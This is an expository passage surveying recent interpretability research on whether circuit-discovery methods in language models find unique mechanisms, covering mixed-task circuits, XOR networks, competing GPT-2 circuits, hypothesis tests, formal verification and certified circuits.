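If an edge's effect really differs between inputs, its average effect may not describe any of them. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this by mixing two tasks in equal parts and searching for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One task was addition, and the other was entity binding, which asks what a box contains after a text has listed the contents of several boxes. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that keep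 the top 5% of edges. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model.

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The high scores therefore did not reveal that the circuit combined two mechanisms. This is especially a problem when looking for a route, because if addition uses an edge from A to B and entity binding uses one from B to C, the mixed circuit contains a path from A through B to C that may not be used in either task.

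A single task can contain a similar mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. One circuit, found on questions about the first object in a list, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

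A one-way failure doesn't prove that the mechanisms are unrelated, because one might include the other. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, but their circuits had a median overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions.

Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping examples before averaging. Their method calculates edge scores for each example, clusters examples with similar scores, and searches for a separate circuit in each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking whether each circuit works on the other clusters. This caution is necessary because the edge scores are gradient estimates, so some clusters may reflect estimation errors instead of differences in how the model works.

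## How many different circuits pass the same tests?

Repeated searches can return different circuits because the estimates are noisy or because several circuits pass the test. Testing every candidate would show which is the case, but this is possible only in very small networks. In larger ones, researchers can search for a second circuit that also passes but shares as little as possible with the first.

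### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They counted its explanations in two ways, one of which starts from circuits:

1. List every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Run each one as a network of its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and keep it if it makes no errors.
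3. Go through its neurons layer by layer. For each neuron, list every way to split its activations into 0 and 1 so that the neuron acts as a logic gate, such as AND or OR.

In this network, 85 circuits made no errors. They had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

For the other count, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each candidate mapping between values and neurons by patching the neurons with their activations from another input. A mapping passed if the network's output changed exactly as the algorithm's would after the same swap. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings that passed for every pair of inputs, with at least one for each algorithm. This total excludes mappings already covered by a larger one.

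Some of these explanations barely differ. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. The circuit's last neuron receives two signals, p and q. In one interpretation this neuron is labeled "not p", and in the next it is labeled "q and not p". The two labels give different outputs only when p and q are both 0, which no input to the network produces.

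Other differences are more substantial. One neuron in the same circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are. The neuron detects that both inputs are 0 if the split comes above the middle value, and that at least one input is 0 if the split comes below it. Either reading can be part of a complete and correct account of the circuit, but they give the same activation different meanings.

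The count of 85 also includes circuits that contain smaller working circuits, because step 2 doesn't require a circuit to be minimal. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

| Median number of explanations | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
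|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The counts from searches that start with circuits are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no significant change. The researchers had expected this because a network that performs more tasks should have less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the two trends would push its number of explanations in opposite directions.

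XOR is also an unusually weak test. Apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs, so a circuit passes if it gets four answers right. Each additional input could rule out some circuits. To try richer data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Joining any of these to the intact first half gives a circuit for the whole network, so many circuits can pass even when the test data are real images. But the part they searched was again tiny, with three neurons in most layers and no attention heads or residual stream.

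### Pushing circuits apart in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 small. (This is a different team from the one that sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER.) They used DiscoGP, a search that learns for each edge whether to keep it, and added a penalty for reusing edges. The search minimises

errors of the circuit + a × size + b × success of the rest of the network + c × overlap with earlier circuits

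where a, b and c set the weight of each term. All edges outside the circuit carry zeros. Accuracy on the indirect object task is the share of sentences in which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

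The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, so the actual overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tests, involving grammar and code documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and the least accurate circuit scored 91.3%.

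The penalty makes the circuits differ more, but even without it, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that both had 100% accuracy and overlapped by 18.5%.

The circuits overlap more in their nodes (64.2%) than in their edges. But each circuit includes roughly 70% of all nodes, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared versions of a small transformer trained to write proofs. They also found that groups of connections sometimes overlapped little more than chance, while sets of attention heads overlapped much more. The overlap in heads fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Edge overlap matters more for a claim about routes, but Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*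 that different edges need not mean different mechanisms.

### The same result with other searches

Chen and colleagues also repeated two older searches on the indirect object task. For ACDC, they changed only the order in which it tests heads within a layer, and this order has no meaning in the network. For EdgePruning, they changed the random seed.

| Search | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Average accuracy |
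|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC with counterfactual values | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
| ACDC with zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |
| EdgePruning, trained to match all output probabilities | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |
| EdgePruning, trained only on the task | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |

No search method returned the same circuit every time, but the amount of agreement varied widely. When ACDC used counterfactual values, about half of a typical circuit appeared in every run, compared with about a seventh when it used zeros. Part of the variation comes from how loose the test is. EdgePruning's circuits had much more in common when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token than when they only had to get the task right. The least similar pair overlapped by 34% under the stricter standard and by 6.4% under the looser one.

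Edge attribution patching has no random element, so Chen and colleagues changed the names in the sentences. This changed the circuits, which overlapped less as the method kept more edges. These differences are weaker evidence of competing explanations because the circuits performed relatively poorly.

### Twenty circuits and a common path

When Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times on the indirect object task, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together the circuits used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, the circuits used 6,560 different edges, and 20 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

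However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues found that the 11 shared edges alone are over 90% accurate. The other 900 or so edges in each circuit, which account for nearly all the differences between circuits, therefore add less than ten percentage points of accuracy.

The edges outside circuit A together do no better than guessing, even though they include 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges. This is another sign that the circuits depend on the edges they share. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the edges outside both circuits disrupt it. In either case, B is not an independent backup that would take over if A failed.

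Chen and colleagues narrowed the 11 edges down to three, which form a single path:

input → MLP 0 → values of head 10.7 → output

This path alone is 86.7% accurate. Removing its three edges from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded these edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Circuits that differ in most of their edges therefore appear to rely on the same short path.

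Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that no edge is indispensable. They split the task into its two sentence patterns and, for each pattern, searched for a circuit without the three edges. The searches succeeded, but splitting the task also made it easier. The right answer is always the first name in one pattern and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either by using position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice.

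They also removed the edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The three edges form a single chain, so removing any one of them cuts the path. Cutting it barely affects the full model, which therefore doesn't need this path to predict the right name. But the edges can't replace one another in the three-edge circuit, where removing any one disconnects the input from the output.

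Removing one edge had already cut the path, so cutting it can't explain the fall to 31% either. The fall must come through other paths that use these edges. This is plausible for the edge into MLP 0, whose output goes to every later layer. It is harder to understand for the other two edges, which carry signals only into and out of head 10.7. That head normally makes the right name less likely, yet with both edges removed the model ranks the wrong name higher about two times in three. The table therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that the full model can do without any one of these edges.

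### Different sums with the same total

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect several circuits. Suppose four edges add 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.3 to the logit difference. The first two and the last two each add up to 2.1, so two circuits with no common edge give the same result. As the number of edges grows, the number of possible circuits grows so fast that such coincidences become hard to avoid.

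The proof makes this precise:

1. Assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution on each test sentence and that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the possible range of each measured score into n narrow intervals. With D scores, there are n^D combinations of intervals.
3. If there are more circuits of a given size than combinations, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination. Their scores are then nearly equal on every sentence. If there are enough circuits, some such pair will also have few edges in common.
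4. The model's top answer can't change if every score moves by less than half of its margin over the runner-up. Two circuits that stay this close to the full model must therefore give the same answers as the full model.

The difficulty between steps 3 and 4 is that counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. Chen and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the circuits' scores are close to the full model's. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if two sets of edges had matching effects and both stayed close to the model, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 contains two accurate circuits with little overlap.

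Step 1 is also a strong assumption. A network may respond almost linearly to small changes, but these circuits set more than 95% of the edges to zero.

The counting argument also has a limit. In the simplified graph used in the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 edges, which gives at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. With one score per sentence and ten intervals per score, the argument guarantees a matching pair of circuits for 45 sentences, but not for 46. The graph used in the experiments has about 32,500 edges, so the argument would cover many more sentences there.

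### All subsets of 12 neurons

Yavuz measured alternative circuits in larger models by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. This experiment used patching, whereas the capital-city experiment zeroed neurons, which removed a nearly constant signal. Each question required two steps. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the model to identify Simba and then answer "Scar".

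For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons with large measured or estimated effects and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of them, including the empty one. For each subset, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if "Simba" then has a higher logit than "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
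|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it had a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, so the difference needs to be tested on new questions.

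Non-overlapping subsets can each flip the answer simply because it was easy to change, without any neuron acting as a backup for another. The neurons' effects were close to additive, with few strong interactions between pairs. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.5, any six neurons flip the answer, so the group splits into two halves that each suffice. With the same neurons and a lead of 3.5, it takes eight to flip the answer, and any two sets of eight share at least four neurons.

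Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer, although Yavuz drew only one random set per question. In a stricter control, patching the chosen neurons with activations from a different two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the lead, so much of the effect may come from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba". Yavuz also identified the non-overlapping subsets from logits alone, without having the model write out its answers.

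This experiment identifies neurons that can change an answer, not those that normally produce it, so it doesn't count circuits in the same sense as the other experiments. It also covers only 12 preselected neurons at the last position of the prompt.

### Did the search find these circuits or build them?

Chen and colleagues say their circuits differ from backup heads and the Hydra effect because their circuits are already active in normal operation. But their main test runs each circuit with all edges outside it set to zero, a state that GPT-2 never enters in normal use. A circuit that works in that state might not do the same job in the intact model.

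Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show how much the choice of replacement values can matter. They altered published circuits to create many others of the same size, then checked in pairs whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also performed better on new inputs. On a task that involves completing a range of years, the better-scoring circuit performed worse in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other sentences, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. On the indirect object task, the figures were 6.1% and 19.5%. They always measured performance on new inputs with values from other sentences, so the comparison favours that baseline. But they also restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases where the better-scoring circuit had performed worse, and this reversed the faithfulness ranking in 96 of them.

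Setting removed edges to zero can't fully explain the variety, since EdgePruning replaces them with counterfactual values and still found circuits that overlapped by only 6.4%. Any search that trains a mask, the list of edges to keep, could also assemble a solution that the model doesn't use. *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks*, a 2022 paper on compact networks, describes earlier research that got reasonable performance from a random, untrained network just by choosing the right connections. GPT-2 is trained, but a mask that selects about 1,000 of its 32,500 edges could still create a solution this way.

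The three-edge path may be an example. In the intact model, head 10.7 attends mainly to the right name and lowers its score. In the three-edge circuit, the head's values receive input but its queries and keys do not, so it has to spread its attention evenly over the sentence. If it still lowers the score of each name it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's score about twice as much, because that name occurs twice, and the right name will end up with the higher score. This explanation is an inference from the wiring that Chen and colleagues did not test, but it would account for the circuit's high accuracy without any of the heads that normally detect the repetition or copy the right name.

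The low accuracy of the rest of the network doesn't rule this out. It suggests that the circuit contains something the model needs, but the search trains for that low accuracy. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains that DiscoGP's completeness term pushes everything outside the circuit towards random predictions. A mask could achieve this by removing a few edges that the remaining network needs, whether or not the circuit uses them as the intact model does.

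A better control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. *Break It Down* (2023), a study of subnetworks that perform parts of a task, did this with its mask training, because masks that worked equally well on random networks would reveal nothing about what the trained model had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for interpretability methods in general. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper also suggests randomising only some layers or using partly trained models, to help show what a result depends on.

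Chen and colleagues repeated their search on a second model, Pythia-160M, and reported their least accurate circuits as well as their averages. These checks show that the search reliably finds different circuits. But the checks don't include a random network, so they don't show how many of those circuits the search could have found if GPT-2 had learned nothing.

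## Are different circuits different mechanisms, and can one be singled out?

Two circuits can share few edges and still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such cases by changing a task's inputs in a way that should not require a new mechanism. They then checked whether circuits found on one kind of input also worked on the others.

### Rare words and common words

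Each input in their copying task has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They sorted words of matched length into four frequency bands and added a control condition that drew on all four. In the counterfactual inputs, random words from the same band replaced the second copy of the five words.

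Seventy-five circuits came from running ACDC three times for each of the five conditions, with new words each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of the inputs correctly in every condition, while the smallest answered 30% to 67% correctly.

| Model | Overlap of circuits from the same band | Overlap of circuits from different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by the edges found in all five conditions |
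|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger. But repeated searches on the same band produced circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, so word frequency explains little of the variation. Comparing only the edges could therefore lead someone to conclude too quickly that the four larger models have a separate mechanism for rare words.

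The circuits mostly worked on one another's inputs. On average, accuracy was only two to three percentage points higher on a circuit's own band than on the others. In the largest model, however, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the smaller ones' edges. If they are right, the smaller circuits describe the same mechanism less completely.

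### A shared core

Keeping only the edges found in all five conditions damaged the circuits badly, especially in the largest model. Keeping those found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition had 0% accuracy by themselves, and about nine in ten of them appeared in just one of the three repeated searches. Most also ranked below the cutoff for inclusion when the researchers scored them with a different method. A slight change in the inputs could easily determine whether a search keeps such an edge.

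The researchers also added each band's own edges to the core shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. However, in every model the gain on the original band equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit. This is surprising because edges found in only one condition added almost nothing once the edges shared by three or more conditions were in place. Either the two groups of edges can replace each other, or the test added every edge outside the core, in which case it would only repeat the finding that complete circuits transfer.

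In a further test that did not rely on the circuits, the researchers ran a model on two inputs with different targets and copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other input's target in at least 94% of cases, and it made almost no difference whether the two inputs came from the same band. The swap works best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The test therefore shows that the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it the same way.

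The models did settle on their final prediction later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through their layers) than for common words (61% to 72%). Bayat Makou and colleagues could not find the cause.

They repeated the main analysis on a task where a verb must agree with its subject, again with 75 circuits. The circuits transferred about as well, and the edges shared by at least three conditions again preserved nearly all their accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, so the size difference seems specific to the copying task.

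### Does the result depend on the ablation?

Circuits did slightly better on their own band, which could be a sign of real specialisation. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with zeros and averages in place of counterfactual values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more a band's own edges added on that band than on the others.

| Model | Counterfactual values | Zeros | Averages |
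|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in all five models with counterfactual values but in none with averages, and it almost disappeared with zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that it probably comes from the counterfactual values rather than from specialised computation.

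The evidence for this is thin in the larger models. With zeros, the circuits of the three largest models barely worked, and adding a band's own edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, which left little room for an advantage to appear. With averages, the advantage in these models was larger than with counterfactual values, but it varied too much to be significant. Only the 160M model both worked reasonably well with zeros and showed no advantage. The larger models could still have a small specialised part.

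### Whole sources or single edges

The way researchers run a circuit can also hide differences between circuits. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components and a search keeps only one of these edges. An edge-level evaluation leaves that edge intact and patches the other two, whereas a source-level evaluation leaves all three intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

For the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy in the 1.4B model was only 12% at edge level but 85 points higher at source level. In the 70M model, the difference was 22 points. However, this core is a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The complete circuits of the 1.4B model already averaged 88% accuracy at edge level, so a source-level evaluation could have raised that average by at most 12 points.

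A more basic flaw of source-level evaluation for tracing a route is that it tests which components belong to the circuit but not how they connect. Two circuits with the same sources and entirely different edges would get the same score.

### A task with two real mechanisms

Good transfer between circuits means little if the tests could never detect two mechanisms, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task that has two. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised during training.

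Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers impaired recall but not copying. The two rules therefore relied on different components in these six models, and the researchers knew this before they searched for circuits.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not show the method would detect mechanisms that compete within an ordinary pretrained model.

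Two bands could also use the same edge at different text positions. The searches include or exclude each edge for all positions at once, so the two circuits would look identical at that edge.

### Four views of uniqueness

Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of one mechanism with many descriptions. They describe a search as sampling from an "equivalence class" of valid subgraphs, which have different edges but compute the same thing. On this view, circuits vary partly because the search is noisy and partly because several small subgraphs can represent one computation. They suggest treating a single circuit as one sample and looking for what many samples share.

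Another possibility is that the model contains several independent pathways. The researchers compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. If computation is distributed in this way, there is no reason to single out one sparse circuit as the mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues came close to this view when they concluded that their searches in GPT-2 small do not converge on a common core. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider their own results compatible with this view but not decisive.

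If a model has independent pathways, removing one should leave the behaviour largely intact until the others are gone too. In the copying task, patching all the edges of one circuit reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. This counts against fully independent pathways for copying, but it is not conclusive, because the counterfactual values on the patched edges might have interfered with the rest of the network. Removing several circuits, separately and together, would test independence more directly.

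An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or allow people to manipulate it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute a similar view to Neel Nanda and others, who propose judging interpretability by success on practical tasks chosen to advance a larger goal. For example, someone who wants to switch off a behaviour could use any circuit that lets them do so reliably. Méloux and colleagues add that people may still want a single explanation because several incompatible ones leave them feeling they haven't understood the system.

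Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the larger goal. They point to edits of a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. The disagreement therefore depends on how explanations perform on new inputs. If two circuits give the same predictions wherever anyone will use them, choosing between them has no practical value. But rules that agree on ordinary sentences can give different answers on others, as the two rules for the indirect object task do when both names occur twice.

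Joshi and colleagues defend the fourth view, that "this is the circuit" is a causal claim and needs stated assumptions. A researcher should specify the quantity of interest, the interventions used to measure it, and which hypotheses those interventions cannot distinguish. A circuit is then unique if it is the only candidate that remains within a defined class. This view is compatible with the other three, since a researcher could state the assumptions and find that one circuit, many circuits or no sparse circuit satisfies them.

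### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Joshi and colleagues separate three claims that papers often conflate. A set of components is sufficient if intervening on it can produce the behaviour, necessary if the behaviour would not have occurred without it, and unique if no other set in the class under consideration is sufficient. They say patching usually supports only the claim of sufficiency.

A set of components can be both sufficient and necessary without being the only such set. Suppose component A feeds only B, and B alone determines the output. Restoring either one in the counterfactual run restores the output, so each is sufficient. Noising either one in the reference run destroys the output, so each is necessary.

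Joshi and colleagues also say that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input, so it needs stronger evidence than an average effect. Such evidence is easier to get in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same input with the component ablated, but the result still depends on the baseline and on which other components are allowed to respond.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half used wording that could imply a stronger causal claim than the method supports, such as calling a result from activation patching "the circuit". They attribute this to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

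### Testing in both directions

Combining noising and denoising helps to distinguish joint from redundant causes, as the tests on logic gates showed. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, applies the same idea to whole circuits. It treats a circuit as one component and everything else as its environment, then asks four questions:

- Sufficiency: does the circuit restore the behaviour when the environment comes from the counterfactual run?
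- Necessity: does the behaviour disappear when only the circuit is noised?
- Completeness: does the environment fail to restore the behaviour without the circuit?
- Independence: does the behaviour survive when only the environment is noised?

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency, and several for necessity, but only one set of nodes had the highest score for both completeness and independence. The tests on the environment therefore separated the candidates, although studies often test only the circuit itself.

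That settled the choice of nodes but not of edges. Different sets of edges among the winning nodes had identical scores on all four tests, and in some cases neither set contained the other. A researcher could therefore tell which components matter but would still have several candidate routes through them.

### Repeating the search

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on new samples and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. This removes edges that one search happened to include, but not edges that every search includes because of the same arbitrary choice. ACDC, for example, could keep the same redundant input each time just because it always tests the heads in the same order.

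Voting can also handle redundant inputs badly. Suppose each search keeps one of two redundant inputs at random. After three searches, one must have appeared at least twice, so the vote keeps it and drops the other. Another three searches could reverse this result, even though it looks stable. With three redundant inputs, there is a 22% chance that each appears exactly once, and then the vote drops all three and breaks the circuit. Redundancy may be why the edges found in every condition preserved only 14% of the accuracy in the largest Pythia model.

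Transfer tests can show that two circuits with different edges work equally well on each other's inputs, which makes it harder to argue that each belongs to a separate mechanism. But they don't show which circuit the model uses, because if a model always had two redundant routes, circuits for both would transfer perfectly to every kind of input.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests.

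- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove edges from those paths.

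They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two from networks compiled from known programs matched the ideals well. Of the four from trained models, one for induction passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. Both are small circuits from toy transformers. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for completing a range of years, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests.

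Both GPT-2 circuits did better on less demanding tests. They were more faithful than random circuits that contained up to 90% of the model's edges. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges, and about half of the other circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. These tests can therefore identify unnecessary edges and rule out a circuit that is no more faithful than a random one.

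These tests can't rule out a second circuit, because none of them involves searching for one. The ideals of independence and minimality also conflict when causes are redundant. Suppose both inputs to an OR gate are active. A circuit with one input is minimal, but it should fail the test of independence, because the other input still produces the behaviour after the circuit is removed. A circuit with both inputs should pass that test but fail the test of minimality, because removing either input changes nothing. No circuit for such a gate can pass all three tests, even if researchers understand the gate completely.

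### Proofs instead of samples

Ordinary tests cover a limited number of inputs and replacement values, and a circuit might fail on values in between. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output over a continuous range of values. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network, and the verifier proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance within that range.

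In tests on small image classifiers, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by a sampling-based search, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the chosen range of inputs. All the circuits from the verified search did, and they were only slightly larger. For images of handwritten digits, the verified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampling-based ones, but each verified search took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

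The verifier can also check a circuit against every replacement value that inputs in a chosen range could produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements passed this stricter test. A verified circuit depends less on one arbitrary choice of replacement value, though it still depends on the chosen range and tolerance. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

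Their proofs about minimality show why even a perfect test can leave more than one circuit to choose from. In their example, a network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six components with XOR, so pairs of identical signals cancel.

| Component | Signal |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂, v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄, v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The whole network outputs x₂, and so does the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Removing any one component from this circuit breaks it, so a search that tests one removal at a time would stop there. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which outputs x₂ on its own. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also outputs x₂, but neither v₂ nor v₄ does so alone.

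Hadad and colleagues call such minimal sufficient sets subset-minimal. They prove that a simple greedy search always finds one if adding components can never make a passing circuit fail, but there may be several. The XOR network has five: v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Choosing the smallest circuit selects v₁ here, but for an OR gate the two one-input circuits would tie.

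### Certified stability

A circuit may also depend on which examples the researchers used. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this dependence by running a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. They include a component if the search selects it nearly every time and exclude it if the search almost never does. They treat the remaining components as undecided and also leave them out of the circuit.

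The guarantee is that the decisions it covers will stay the same if anyone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the probability of leaving an example out of a subset, and τ is the share of subsets that must agree. With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees, covering up to 59 changes in the paper's tests. All the guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

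On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the best certified circuit contained 12.9% of the model's edges, while the circuit from the ordinary search contained 30%. Both had 100% accuracy, so certification evidently removed many edges that the task didn't need.

The results for images are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, while the full model was 7% accurate. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the right concepts. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. The large gap in accuracy also makes it doubtful that the circuits explain what the model does.

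The certificate covers changes to the examples but not to the search method, the baseline or the units. Another method could produce a different circuit with an equally valid certificate. If two inputs are redundant and the search selects each on half of the subsets, neither comes close to 95%, so the certified circuit omits both.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers that make causal claims should state the assumptions those claims depend on, as is customary in economics. They mainly object that researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it established the cause.

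They first audited ten papers on circuits, learned features and related methods.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
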